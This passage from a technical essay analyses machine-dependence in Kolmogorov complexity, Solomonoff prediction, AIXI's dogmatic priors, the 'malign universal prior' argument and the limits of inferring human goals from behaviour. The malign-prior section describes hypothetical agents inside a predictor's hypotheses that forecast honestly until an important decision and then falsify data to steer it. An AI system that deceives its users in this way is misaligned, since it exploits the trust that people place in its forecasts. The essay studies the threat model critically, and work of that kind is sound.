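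The distinction does separate good models from bad ones in some cases. Alexey Milovanov proved that some strings of length 4k have a strong model with a complexity of about k bits and 2^(2k) members. Any standard model of such a string from a simple search either is not strong or misses these values by some fixed fraction of k. A short program that always halts can also compute a strong minimal statistic from any other sufficient statistic of the same string, without access to the string itself. One would want a restored recording to have this property too.

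But many strings have no useful strong model. Vereshchagin and Shen construct n-bit strings with an ordinary sufficient statistic of about n/3 bits, where every strong model falls short of this statistic by about n/3 bits, even if the program that extracts the model from the string is allowed n/3 bits. There is also no algorithm for finding the right level of detail, which is where the graph of the structure function comes down to its limit. Even given x and its exact complexity, no algorithm can locate this region to within a tenth of the string's length.

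The error terms also grow. Vereshchagin and Shen need a slack on the order of √(n log n), rather than log n, to show that strings with strong models can have structure functions of almost any shape. For a string of a trillion bits, log n is 40 and √(n log n) is about six million.

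## The universal prior in prediction and in action

Solomonoff's universal prior is a simplicity prior over every computable hypothesis about a stream of data. Changing the universal machine changes the prior's weights by a bounded factor. This causes only a limited number of extra errors in a system that only predicts, but it may permanently worsen the performance of a system that acts, because the system's early beliefs influence what evidence it sees.

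### What a change of machine costs a predictor

Suppose a computable random process μ generates the stream one bit at a time. At each step the predictor states a probability that the next bit will be 1. Its squared error is the square of the difference between this number and the true probability under μ. Solomonoff proved that the expected squared errors over the whole infinite future add up to at most

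(ln 2)/2 × K(μ).

Leon Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* gives a version of the proof. The universal prior's forecast is a weighted mixture that includes μ with a weight of about 2^-K(μ), so it gives every string at least 2^-K(μ) times the probability that μ gives it. A predictor's log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of μ by at most K(μ) bits, however long the string. A chain rule splits the expected excess into one contribution per prediction, and a standard inequality limits each prediction's squared error to (ln 2)/2 times that prediction's contribution.

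Switching to a different machine changes only K(μ) in the bound. Tromp's Brainfuck interpreter takes 829 bits on the lambda machine, so a source with a k-bit Brainfuck program has a lambda program of at most k + 829 bits. Using the lambda machine instead of Brainfuck therefore raises the bound on total squared error by at most 0.3466 × 829, or about 287. Averaged over the first trillion predictions, that is less than 3 × 10^-10 per prediction.

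The bound limits how many errors the predictor makes in total, but not when it makes them. If the sequence x is deterministic, the predictor makes at most K(x) wrong guesses, and the change of machine can raise that limit by up to 829. The predictor could make those extra errors in its first 829 guesses. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that if the shortest program for the sequence has more than m bits, the predictor is not guaranteed to make fewer than m errors.

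*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) illustrates the problem with a string of ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. On a machine with the second pattern built in, the second program is shorter. Predictors based on these two machines almost surely converge as data accumulate, but they may disagree sharply about the eleventh bit, so their long-run convergence doesn't help someone who has to bet on that bit.

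The constant bound also holds more reliably for forecasts than for the weights of single hypotheses. Lang considers an alternative to 2^-K, in which a hypothesis's weight is the probability that random code describes it. He reports an argument by Cole Wyeth, a researcher on AIXI, that changing the machine can shrink some of these weights by an unbounded factor. The forecasts still agree up to a constant factor, but anyone arguing about a particular hypothesis has to specify which weights they are using.

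### When the loss keeps growing

The 829 bits are added only once because the interpreter appears only at the start of the program. In *Lambda Calculus Prior*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski describes a prior for which he thinks this overhead recurs. Solomonoff's mixture has an additive guarantee, so its log loss is at most that of any computable predictor plus a constant. Demski's prior has a multiplicative guarantee, in which the other predictor's loss is also multiplied by some factor greater than 1.

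Suppose that even the best possible predictor of a noisy stream loses half a bit per symbol, or 500,000 bits over a million symbols. A bound with an additive constant of 829 bits limits the universal predictor's loss to 500,829 bits. If the bound instead multiplies the best predictor's loss by 1.1, the limit is 550,000 bits plus a constant, and the gap between the limit and the best predictor's loss keeps growing as the stream continues. The factor adds nothing for a deterministic stream, because the best predictor loses no bits.

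The factor comes from the way Demski supplies randomness. A universal machine reads coin flips, while Demski's version draws a random lambda term, runs it, and draws another whenever the output ends in something other than a list of bits. A random term acts like a coin flip only some of the time. It may, for example, expand into a long run of zeros instead. A hypothesis that needs fair coin flips therefore loses some probability with each flip.

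Demski has not proved that the additive guarantee fails. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, objected that weighting lambda terms by length, and letting each term describe a whole probability distribution, should give a prior as good as Solomonoff's. Wyeth objected that the comparison is unfair because ordinary lambda calculus does not allow infinitely long programs, whereas a lambda calculus with built-in randomness should match the standard machines exactly. These objections suggest that the fault lies in Demski's encoding of randomness rather than in lambda calculus, since Tromp's lambda machine, for instance, reads raw bits. But the example shows that an additive bound requires more than the ability to express every computation. The translation must also add at most a fixed number of bits to the program, however much random input the hypothesis uses.

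Neth raises a more general difficulty. Defenders of Solomonoff prediction usually reply that all versions of the prior converge when critics object that it depends on the choice of machine, and that computable approximations exist when critics object that no program can compute it. Neth's dilemma is that the approximations need not converge, so defenders can't rely on both replies at once.

The proof uses a construction by Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor p, it builds a sequence by always choosing the bit to which p assigns a lower probability, with 0 for ties. The sequence is computable because p is, yet p never gives the actual next bit a probability above one half. Its squared error is at least 1/4 at every step, so the total grows without limit and no version of Solomonoff's bound can hold for p. p also gives the whole sequence a probability of zero.

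A second approximation may have a different blind spot and give p's sequence a positive probability. Neth cites a theorem by Nielsen and Stewart which implies that one of the two must then assign positive probability to polarization, in which shared evidence drives them towards complete disagreement. Admitting only approximations with the same blind spots would rule out some computable patterns in advance, and the prior was supposed to be able to learn all of them.

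Neth proves that convergence is not guaranteed, which is weaker than proving that practical approximations will diverge. Two approximations might agree on every stream anyone ever observes, but that agreement would depend on the particular programs and streams, and the invariance theorem does not establish it.

### An agent built on the universal prior

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It interacts with an unknown environment in cycles. In each cycle, the agent chooses an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that selects an action for every possible history. An environment ν is a program that gives the probability of each percept, given the history and the latest action. AIXI combines all computable environments into a mixture

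ξ = Σ w(ν) ν, with weights w(ν) = 2^-K(ν),

and follows the policy with the highest expected reward under ξ. Later rewards count for less, and the total is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. AIXI is uncomputable, but theorists use it as a model of what a very capable agent would do.

Leike and Hutter show that an unlucky choice of machine can make AIXI follow almost any policy. They call the resulting prior dogmatic. To construct it, they start with any computable policy π, such as doing nothing, and a small number ε.

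Leike and Hutter then define an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π. After the first departure from π, it gives a reward of 0 forever, which they call "hell". The new prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2. The prior is still universal because every computable environment keeps some positive weight.

Suppose the agent has followed π so far. The hell environment and the ordinary mixture have assigned the same probability to every percept, so observations have not changed their relative weights, and the agent still gives hell a probability of 1/(1 + ε). If the agent departs from π, it gets no reward in hell and at most 1 under the ordinary mixture, so its expected reward is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. If it stays with π, its expected reward is whatever the ordinary mixture predicts for π. Whenever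 that is more than ε, following π is the only optimal action.

With ε = 1/1,000, the agent will keep doing nothing as long as it expects this to earn more than a thousandth of the maximum reward, even if the full reward is one action away. Leike and Hutter estimate that the ordinary machine needs at most log(1/ε) extra bits, rounded up, to run on the dogmatic one, which is only 10 bits here. A 10-bit change would cause a pure predictor at most 3.5 units of squared error, but it may cause AIXI to lose nearly all the reward it could ever have earned.

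A second construction works for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps. The machine reads m random bits before anything else and uses them to scramble the agent's first m actions. Averaged over the random bits, the agent's percepts no longer depend on its actions, so every policy is optimal. This takes up to m bits.

### Why experience does not correct the prior

A predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, so every forecast is tested, whereas AIXI sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. Its forecasts about its own policy converge to the truth, but its beliefs about other actions may never be tested. Under the dogmatic prior, AIXI can learn something new only by departing from π, and the prior makes doing so look disastrous. AIXI also discounts later rewards, which limits the time in which exploration can prove worthwhile.

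For example, suppose an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If π gets every third bit right, it earns 1/3 on average. A dogmatic AIXI copies π, although random guessing would earn 1/2. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI succeeds at this task if it maximizes only the next reward. A Bayesian agent also learns to act well in ergodic Markov decision processes, environments in which it can always get from any state to any other, if its planning horizon grows without limit.

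One remedy is to add exploration that does not depend on expected reward. The agent BayesExp does this, and on any machine its average performance approaches the optimum in every computable environment. But it has to take actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The standard it meets is also weak, since an agent can satisfy it by falling into an inescapable trap and then acting optimally inside.

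One could instead exclude bad machines by requiring short interpreters in both directions between the chosen machine and a reference machine. The reference machine would still need a justification, and the rule would not reliably exclude dogmatic priors. An interpreter that runs the dogmatic machine on the ordinary one takes at most K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) bits plus a constant, where K(U) is the length of the ordinary machine's description of itself. On Tromp's lambda machine this description takes 232 bits, and a policy like doing nothing adds few more. A dogmatic machine could therefore plausibly meet Levin's informal standard of a few hundred bits. Markus Müller tried to find a natural machine by studying how easily machines simulate one another, but the stationary distribution he was looking for does not exist.

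### Optimality without a neutral machine

Theorists had proved that AIXI is optimal in several senses, including Pareto optimality, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Any two different policies act differently after some history. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the first policy's action and 0 forever otherwise. The second policy does worse there, so it cannot dominate the first. Pareto optimality therefore does not distinguish AIXI from an agent that does nothing, whichever universal Turing machine defines AIXI's prior.

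A second standard was Legg-Hutter intelligence, which Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. It scores a policy by its average expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition if it and the measure use the same universal Turing machine, but it can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if they use different ones.

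It is easy to rig the measure against a given AIXI. Suppose an environment gives reward 0 forever if the agent's first action is the one this AIXI would take, and reward 1 forever if it is any other. If this environment has a weight of 0.999 and the ordinary mixture has a weight of 0.001, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any policy with a different first action scores at least 0.999. As with the dogmatic prior, ten bits are enough to reverse the ranking. Anyone who argues that a powerful agent will resemble AIXI therefore has to specify which AIXI they mean.

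AIXI also depends on a choice that its usual definition leaves implicit. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examine this choice in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, although they call AIXI "nearly parameter-free". Some programs in the mixture stop producing output, so the probabilities of the next percepts can add up to less than 1. One can interpret the missing probability as a chance of death or as ignorance about what comes next, and for general goals the two interpretations require different calculations of expected value. The amount of missing probability also depends on the machine.

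AIXI also treats its own actions as inputs from outside the world it is predicting. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a variant that uses Solomonoff's prior to predict actions and percepts together, as a single stream. The two priors do not agree up to a constant, even though both are universal. In an environment where each percept copies the last action, some sequence of actions makes the variant's probability for the correct percepts shrink to zero, while AIXI's usual prior keeps that probability above a fixed positive number. The proof lets an adversary choose the actions, so a real agent of this kind might never encounter them. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 also lets the variant learn any deterministic environment. Still, the invariance constant covers a change of machine, but not every change in what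 the prior describes.

### Hypotheses with agents inside

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that the universal prior may be dangerous even if it only makes forecasts. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument in detail. Suppose somebody uses the prior to predict a camera's data and bases important decisions on the forecasts. One hypothesis simulates our universe and outputs the camera's data. Another simulates a different universe, with simple laws, in which intelligent life evolves. Its inhabitants work out that someone's universal prior may include their universe. They simulate other universes, find the camera, and reproduce its data in some physical process from which the hypothesis takes its output. When an important decision comes up, they change the data to suit their own goals.

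Both hypotheses fit everything observed so far. K ignores running time, so the enormous simulations add nothing to the length of the program. The program doesn't need explicit instructions for deception either, because the plan arises from the inhabitants' own reasoning. The odds therefore depend on a comparison of two description lengths:

- L(direct) = K(our universe) + K(the camera, given our universe)
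- L(agents) = K(their universe) + K(the output channel) + K(which data they imitate) + K(when they intervene), where each term after the first takes the earlier ones as given.

The agents' hypothesis has the advantage if L(direct) is greater than L(agents). *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) quotes a version by Wei Dai in which both universes have the same physics. The physics then cancels out of the difference between the two lengths, which leaves the starting conditions and two pointers, one to the real predictor and one to its simulation.

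The following table converts Xu's rough estimates into bits. The figure for making the attempt comes from Christiano's comments on *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*

| Term | Estimate | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a universe with agents and an output channel | 10 to 1,000 bytes | 80 to 8,000 |
| Cost of the attempt, if agents make it with a 1% chance | 1 in 100 | about 7 |
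| Saving from targeting only machines that favor the agents | 1 in a million to 1 in a billion | 20 to 30 |
| Saving from targeting only important decisions | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| Information that identifies the predictor's situation | at least a million bytes | at least 8 million |

The last entry is by far the largest, so the result depends on how much of that information each hypothesis has to specify. Solomonoff's prior does not assume that an intelligent being is making the observations. Under the prior, the data could come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so singling out a camera that somebody uses for prediction takes a lot of information. A hypothesis involving the agents can leave out much of this information, because the agents only care about decision-makers.

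However, a direct hypothesis could use the same shortcut if it had a short definition of intelligence. It could simulate our universe and look for intelligent decision-makers. Wyeth argues that such a definition cannot be much longer than the physics of the agents' universe, since that universe is full of intelligent life and so itself provides a definition. If he is right, most of the eight million bits cancel, and the agents cannot have a large advantage.

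The remaining difference is between short programs, where the choice of machine matters most. Xu uses Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid world with complex behavior, as an example of a universe that a short program can produce. Xu lists programs for it that take 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. The longest is 720 bits longer than the shortest, whereas the two kinds of targeting save 30 to 40 bits. Even for Tromp's two closely related languages, the invariance theorem guarantees a ranking only when the margin exceeds 747 bits. These estimates therefore do not show that the agents' hypothesis is shorter on every reasonable machine.

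Xu accepts that the constant can be large but sees it as an opportunity for the agents, who can target predictors whose machine gives their universe a short program. The argument then needs only one suitable universe for the machine actually in use. This is a fair reply to the claim that the prior is safe. But it makes the danger depend on the particular machine. Nobody can settle whether the danger exists by computing K, and the invariance theorem supports neither side.

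Several other objections concern individual terms. In the exchange with Christiano, a critic argued that the agents cannot know which physical events their universe's program turns into output. A small machine with 80 output instructions, each of which could write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing, has 3^80 possibilities, so a blind guess would take about 127 bits. Christiano replied that the direct hypothesis faces the same difficulty, since reading a camera also takes a complicated output rule. The agents can also prepare many channels at once and choose those that a short program is likely to read. This reply shows that the agents may have an advantage in this term, but not how large it is.

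The agents' hypothesis must also specify when they intervene. Wyeth points out that moments with short descriptions become rarer over time, so a predictor that sees no interference should eventually predict that none will come. But this may take many years, because the complexity of a date grows very slowly. Wei Dai adds that the agents can abandon simulations in which they have already intervened and start new ones from the present, which would maintain the simulations' total weight.

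The agents must also evolve early enough for a short program to locate them, have a great deal of computing power, and care about what happens in other universes. Groups with opposing goals might cancel each other out, although Xu suggests that a hundred equally influential groups could avoid most conflicts by each acting with a probability of 1%. Wyeth considers the argument coherent but guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". Matolcsi, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks that the worry does not depend on Solomonoff induction and that a more general argument can support it. If so, choosing a better machine would not remove the worry.

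Solomonoff's bound applies even if the agents exist, and their hypothesis loses weight whenever it makes a confident false forecast. But the agents can forecast accurately for as long as they like and save a false forecast for a decision that matters. One false forecast adds at most one unit of squared error, and changing the interpreter alone can raise the bound by 287.

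## Inferring a person's goals from behaviour by simplicity

An AI system meant to help people has to learn what they want, and one obvious source is what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning infers goals from behavior by searching for a reward function, a rule that gives every action in every situation a number, under which the observed behavior makes sense. Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published application in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A model with 360 million parameters learned from 110 million Google Maps trips how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and it improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

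Most of these methods assume that people choose rationally, apart from random mistakes. But people also make systematic mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who ignores the student's overconfidence might conclude that the student likes losing sleep over a paper and handing it in late.

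The observer therefore has to infer the person's goals and mistakes together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behavior alone cannot determine both, even with a simplicity prior. They prove that some absurd explanations are at most c bits more complex than the simplest explanation, where c depends on the programming language. Concluding from this that simplicity cannot identify the person's goals requires either a very small c or a further claim that they support but do not prove.

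### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann use two functions to describe a person. The reward function R gives each combination of state and action a number between −1 and 1. The planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, which here means a choice of action for every state. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

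The observer is assumed to know the person's whole policy, which is what the person would do in every situation, including what they would say if asked about their goals. More observation therefore can't help.

Compatibility does not restrict R, because for any reward function there is a planner that turns it into π. A world with two states and two actions has four policies. If each reward can only be 0 or 1, there are 16 reward functions, and a planner assigns one of the four policies to each, so there are 4^16 planners. For each reward function, exactly 4^15 of these planners, about a billion, produce the observed policy. An observer who starts by treating all planner-reward pairs as equally likely will therefore still find all 16 reward functions equally likely after learning the person's full policy.

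Acting on a guess about a person's goals is risky. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy an AI follows, there is some reward function for which its regret, the shortfall from the best achievable result, is at least half of the worst possible regret. "No free lunch" theorems like this one usually stop holding when simpler hypotheses get more weight, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this one still holds.

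### Five explanations of one routine

Suppose Ann chooses every morning and every evening whether to run or sit on the sofa. She runs in the morning and sits on the sofa in the evening. The intended explanation is that she would like to run both times but is too tired to make herself run in the evening. On this explanation, her reward is 1 for running and 0 for sitting on the sofa. Her planner picks the action with the higher reward in the morning, and picks the sofa in the evening whatever the rewards are.

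Armstrong and Mindermann give three degenerate pairs that are compatible with any policy π:

- (p_π, 0) has a reward of 0 for everything and an "indifferent" planner, which returns π for every reward function.
- (p_g, R_π) has a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else. The greedy planner p_g picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- (−p_g, −R_π) reverses both signs. The anti-greedy planner −p_g picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

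The intended pair also has a mirror image, (−p, −R). The planner −p reverses the sign of its input and then applies p, so −p(R) = p(−R). Therefore −p(−R) = p(R), and the mirror image produces the same behavior as the intended pair. The table shows a check of all five pairs on Ann's routine.

| Pair | Morning reward (run, sofa) | Evening reward (run, sofa) | What the planner picks |
|---|---|---|---|
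| Intended (p, R) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Higher reward in the morning, sofa in the evening |
| Indifferent (p_π, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Run in the morning, sofa in the evening |
| Greedy (p_g, R_π) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Higher reward |
| Anti-greedy (−p_g, −R_π) | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Lower reward |
| Sign-flipped (−p, −R) | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Lower reward in the morning, sofa in the evening |

Every row predicts that Ann runs in the morning and sits on the sofa in the evening, but a helpful machine would act very differently depending on which row it inferred. With the intended reward, it would help Ann to go running in the evening. With the indifferent pair, it would have no reason to do anything, and with the greedy pair, it would protect her routine exactly as it is. With the anti-greedy reward, it would reverse her routine, and with the sign-flipped reward, it would keep her on the sofa all day.

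### Why the rival explanations cost few extra bits

The proof uses six basic operations, each of which should have a short program in any sensible language:

- f1 turns a planner p into the pair (p, 0).
- f2 turns a reward function R into the pair (p_g, R).
- f3 turns a pair (p, R) into the policy p(R).
- f4 turns a pair (p, R) into (−p, −R).
- f5 turns a policy π into the indifferent planner p_π.
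- f6 turns a policy π into the reward function R_π.

Combined, they can turn any compatible pair into each of its rivals. Applying f3, f5 and f1 in that order extracts the policy, wraps it in an indifferent planner and attaches a zero reward, which yields (p_π, 0). Applying f3, f6 and f2 yields (p_g, R_π), and then applying f4 yields (−p_g, −R_π). Applying f4 alone to the intended pair negates both its planner and its reward.

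Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if none of these four routes adds more than c bits to the complexity of a pair. Their Proposition 7 states that in a c-reasonable language the three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest compatible pair. This holds because the route from the simplest compatible pair to a degenerate pair adds at most c bits, and the degenerate pair is also compatible, so it can't have fewer bits than the simplest one.

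Proposition 8 states that (p, R) and (−p, −R) differ in complexity by at most c bits. Flipping the signs of either pair produces the other and adds at most c bits.

These proofs depend mainly on the definition of c-reasonable. Each route is a fixed computation, so every universal machine is c-reasonable for some c. But c is huge on a machine that encodes the intended pair as a one-bit program and every other pair as an extremely long one. Armstrong and Mindermann mention such machines and exclude them by requiring a c that is "intuitively low enough", but they don't give a number.

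### How small c would have to be

If c is 10, a simplicity prior could favor one pair over another by 2^10 (1,024) to 1, and the propositions do not determine which pair it would favor. If the intended pair is the simplest, both propositions still hold, but the prior might favor that pair over each of its four rivals by 1,024 to 1. An AI that relied on simplicity would then probably infer Ann's goals correctly.

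The propositions alone therefore support "cannot distinguish" only if c is at most a few bits. With c = 1, the odds between the intended pair and its mirror image can't exceed 2 to 1. That limit stays below 20 to 1 only if c is less than about 4.3.

Tromp's binary lambda calculus gives an idea of what c might be in a real language. We can write a pair as a function that passes p and R to whatever function it receives, allow only two reward values, and measure each pair by the length of its shortest lambda term. A wrapper that turns any such pair into the indifferent planner with a constant reward then takes 26 bits. One that flips both signs takes 85 bits, most of them for negating a reward function. These are upper bounds, since shorter wrappers may exist. But with only these bounds, the propositions allow odds of up to 67 million to 1 against the indifferent pair and 4 × 10^25 to 1 between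 a person's goals and their opposites.

The sign flip is still the most convincing part of the argument, though the propositions don't capture why. The shortest program for the mirror image may produce it directly, without wrapping the original program. A planner that looks for the lowest number is about as long as one that looks for the highest, and a list of things to avoid is about as long as a list of things to seek. So the two pairs may well differ by only a bit or two, in either direction. One can even build a universal machine on which they are exactly equal in length, by starting every program with a bit that controls whether the signs are flipped. This lengthens no program by more than one bit. On that machine, a simplicity prior gives the same probability to Ann's actual goals and to their opposites.

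### What the intended pair adds to the behavior

If the intended pair were much more complex than the simplest one, the exact value of c would hardly matter. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the complexity of a reasonable pair is not close to the minimum (Conjecture 9). They define "reasonable" as agreeing with human judgments about rationality, so they can't compute such a pair, and their support for the conjecture is qualitative.

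The chain rule shows what the conjecture requires. Every compatible pair determines the policy, so

K(p, R) = K(π) + K(p, R | π*) + O(1),

where π* is the shortest program for the policy. The indifferent pair has a complexity of K(π) + O(1), so the minimum is also K(π) up to a constant. The intended pair's excess over the minimum is therefore the number of bits needed to specify it for someone who already has π*. By the coding theorem, all compatible pairs together have a prior weight of at most a constant times 2^-K(π). If the excess is d bits, the probability of the intended pair given the behavior is 2^-d, up to a constant factor. With an excess of 1,000 bits the prior would practically rule out the truth, and an error of 26 or 85 bits would make no difference. With an excess of five bits, everything would depend on the language.

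Armstrong and Mindermann offer several reasons to expect a large excess. First, a full account of a person's planner has to include how strong each bias is and when it applies. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, judgments about rationality vary. Americans and Indians explain the same behavior differently, people disagree about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambles, and the order of the questions in a survey can change what people say about their own values. Third, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer goals from behavior, without success.

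The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo objected that none of this establishes the conjecture. A person's behavior is very complex, so the intended pair may be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the policy. The degenerate pairs contain the policy, and if the shortest way to write down the policy is to write down p and R and apply p to R, then the degenerate pairs contain the intended pair plus a wrapper. They would be slightly longer than the intended pair, so a prior that prefers shorter programs would choose the intended pair.

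This possibility is less strange than it may sound. Researchers usually learn reward functions because they compress behavior, and Armstrong and Mindermann themselves point out that a reward function is usually much more succinct than a policy. A program containing the rules of chess, the goal of winning and a search procedure is short, but a table of its move in every position would be enormous. Ann's example is too small to show this, because her whole policy takes only two bits, and no theory of her motives could be shorter.

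Armstrong replied that the intended pair contains information that the policy does not. From p and R one can compute a bias function, which measures how far the person's behavior in each state falls short of the best they could do by their own goals. This function is zero everywhere for the indifferent and greedy pairs, and constant for the anti-greedy pair. The intended pair generates both the policy and a complicated bias function, so it must be at least about as complex as the shortest program that generates both. Armstrong compared this to file compression, where a file that unpacks into two images must be larger than one that unpacks into only one of them, as long as the images are at least slightly independent.

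Kokotajlo answered that this assumes the conclusion. The chain rule supports him, because the relevant quantity is the complexity of the bias function given π*. If the shortest program for Ann's behavior computes what she wants and then distorts how she pursues it, a few more instructions are enough to read off her biases, so including them adds almost nothing to the length of the description. Armstrong accepted that this was possible. But the derivation would have to be simple, and he took nobody having found it as evidence that it doesn't exist.

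That evidence is weak, because a derivation can be short and still be impossible to carry out. If Kokotajlo is right, one such derivation is to run all programs of length K(π) until one produces π, then read the planner and the reward out of that program. The instructions are short, apart from the logarithmic number of bits needed to state K(π), but no one could ever run the search on a human being. The failure of philosophers and economists shows that no simple and practical method is easy to find, but Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on whether a method is practical.

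The variation in human judgment is better evidence. If two people give different explanations of the same behavior, at most one of them can have found the simplest. Suppose that each of roughly eight billion people would divide Ann's behavior into goals and mistakes in a different way. Most of these explanations would then take about 33 bits to pick out. This lower bound is hardly larger than the 26-bit wrapper. The excess would clearly exceed the error terms if a reasonable explanation had to include answers to, say, a thousand independent questions about which of a person's habits are mistakes, and none of those answers were contained in the shortest program for the behavior. This seems plausible for a human being, but nobody has measured it.

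### Whether the argument proves too much

Kokotajlo also argued that the same reasoning would discredit Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, in physics. Physicists explain events E by laws L and initial conditions C, with L(C) = E. One can always replace these with empty initial conditions and the law "E happens", adding only a few bits of complexity. Few people conclude that simplicity can't help find the laws of nature.

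Armstrong replied that predicting events corresponds to learning the policy, which simplicity may do well, but that dividing the policy into a planner and a reward is a further step. With unlimited data and computing power, physicists could finish their work, but somebody who wanted to satisfy Ann's preferences would still have to decide what they are. Kokotajlo pointed out that physicists also need to divide their theory, into laws and initial conditions, because they work out what would have happened otherwise by changing the conditions and keeping the laws. However, the policy in Armstrong and Mindermann's setting already covers what Ann would do in every situation. It leaves open only what she would do if she were better at getting what she wants, and a machine would need that information to help her. This is also why a double negation is harmless in a physical theory but not in a theory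 of Ann's motives. In physics the two signs cancel in every prediction, but the machine would take the reward R out of the planner-reward pair and maximize it.

Another participant argued that a very large number N of explanations are about as complex as the intended one, so its chance of being the simplest is about 1/N. Kokotajlo replied that the simplest theory is not a random pick from similar theories, since adding a twist to a theory makes it longer. But up to about 2^k twists can each add k bits, so together the twisted theories may have as much weight as the original. Kraft's inequality keeps their total weight from exceeding the original's by more than a constant factor, but this doesn't help if the twisted theories start from something simpler than the intended pair.

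Excluding the degenerate pairs individually would not solve the problem. Armstrong estimated that two bits of information are enough to rule out all three, but slightly less degenerate pairs would take their place. For Ann, a hybrid could use the indifferent pair in the morning and the greedy pair in the evening. Its reward would be 0 for everything in the morning and 1 for the sofa in the evening, and it would fit her routine perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann use a construction of this kind to argue against the proposal that the planner and the reward should be about equally complex. Armstrong expected that anyone who managed to exclude all such pairs would by then have specified the intended pair by hand.

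Taking running time into account doesn't help much either. The appendix to the paper considers measures that add the running time of a pair, or its logarithm, to the program length. The indifferent planner doesn't use the reward, so it runs about as fast as the policy itself and remains one of the simplest explanations by these measures.

Kokotajlo still suspected, for other reasons, that simplicity is insufficient to infer a person's goals. The simplest program that produces a person's behavior might simulate a universe whose inhabitants have written that behavior down, as in Christiano's argument about the universal prior. Or the program might have many parts, none of which is clearly a planner or a reward. People would then have to debate which parts a machine should serve and which it should improve on.

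### Learning rewards from people who make mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who agree about each other's goals must share "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Later work has mostly studied how much must be assumed and what happens when the assumptions are wrong.

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data with a neural network. They simulated agents with biases such as shortsightedness and overconfidence moving through small grid worlds toward rewarding squares. They gave the network 8,000 examples, from which it inferred the rewards. They then measured what share of the maximum true reward an ideal planner would obtain by pursuing the inferred rewards. The average was 86% when they first trained the network to imitate an optimal agent and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together,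 and 3% when they skipped the first step.

The network without the first step was nevertheless better at predicting behavior. With an optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72% of the actions correctly in new grids, compared with 64% for the network that started from an optimal planner. So the network that predicted the agent's behavior better gave an almost worthless account of its goals. This experiment used a particular network instead of a simplicity prior, and simulated agents instead of people, so it does not test Conjecture 9. But it shows that the problem also arises in practice, and that inferring people's goals depends heavily on the assumption that they are close to optimal.

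Assuming a planner and hoping it is about right is not enough. Even when the planner is known perfectly, behavior determines the reward "only up to a state-dependent potential" (*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, 2026). One can give the agent a bonus Φ for entering a state and take it back when the agent leaves, adjusting for the discount rate γ, which reduces the value of later rewards. This adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward, which is harmless because it does not change which policies are better than others.

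The bonuses stop being harmless if the observer has the discount rate slightly wrong. Suppose the observer assumes γ₁ while the person uses γ₂. Apart from a fixed starting amount, the bonuses over a whole lifetime then leave a remainder of (γ₁ − γ₂) times the discounted sum of all later values of Φ. With rates of 0.99 and 0.98 the factor is only 0.01, but if Φ is a thousand times larger than the real rewards, the remainder is still about ten times as large as those rewards. A simplicity prior offers little protection, because multiplying Φ by a thousand takes only about ten bits.

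Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove general results of this kind, using a distance between reward functions that is 0 if both rank all policies in the same way and can be at most 1. For the standard models of behavior, any error about the discount rate or about how actions affect the world, however small, can leave the inferred reward at least 0.5 from the true one, which makes the two nearly unrelated. But a wrong estimate of how noisy the person's choices are does no harm. The large errors are worst cases over all reward functions, and Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of them, provided the true reward is still allowed.

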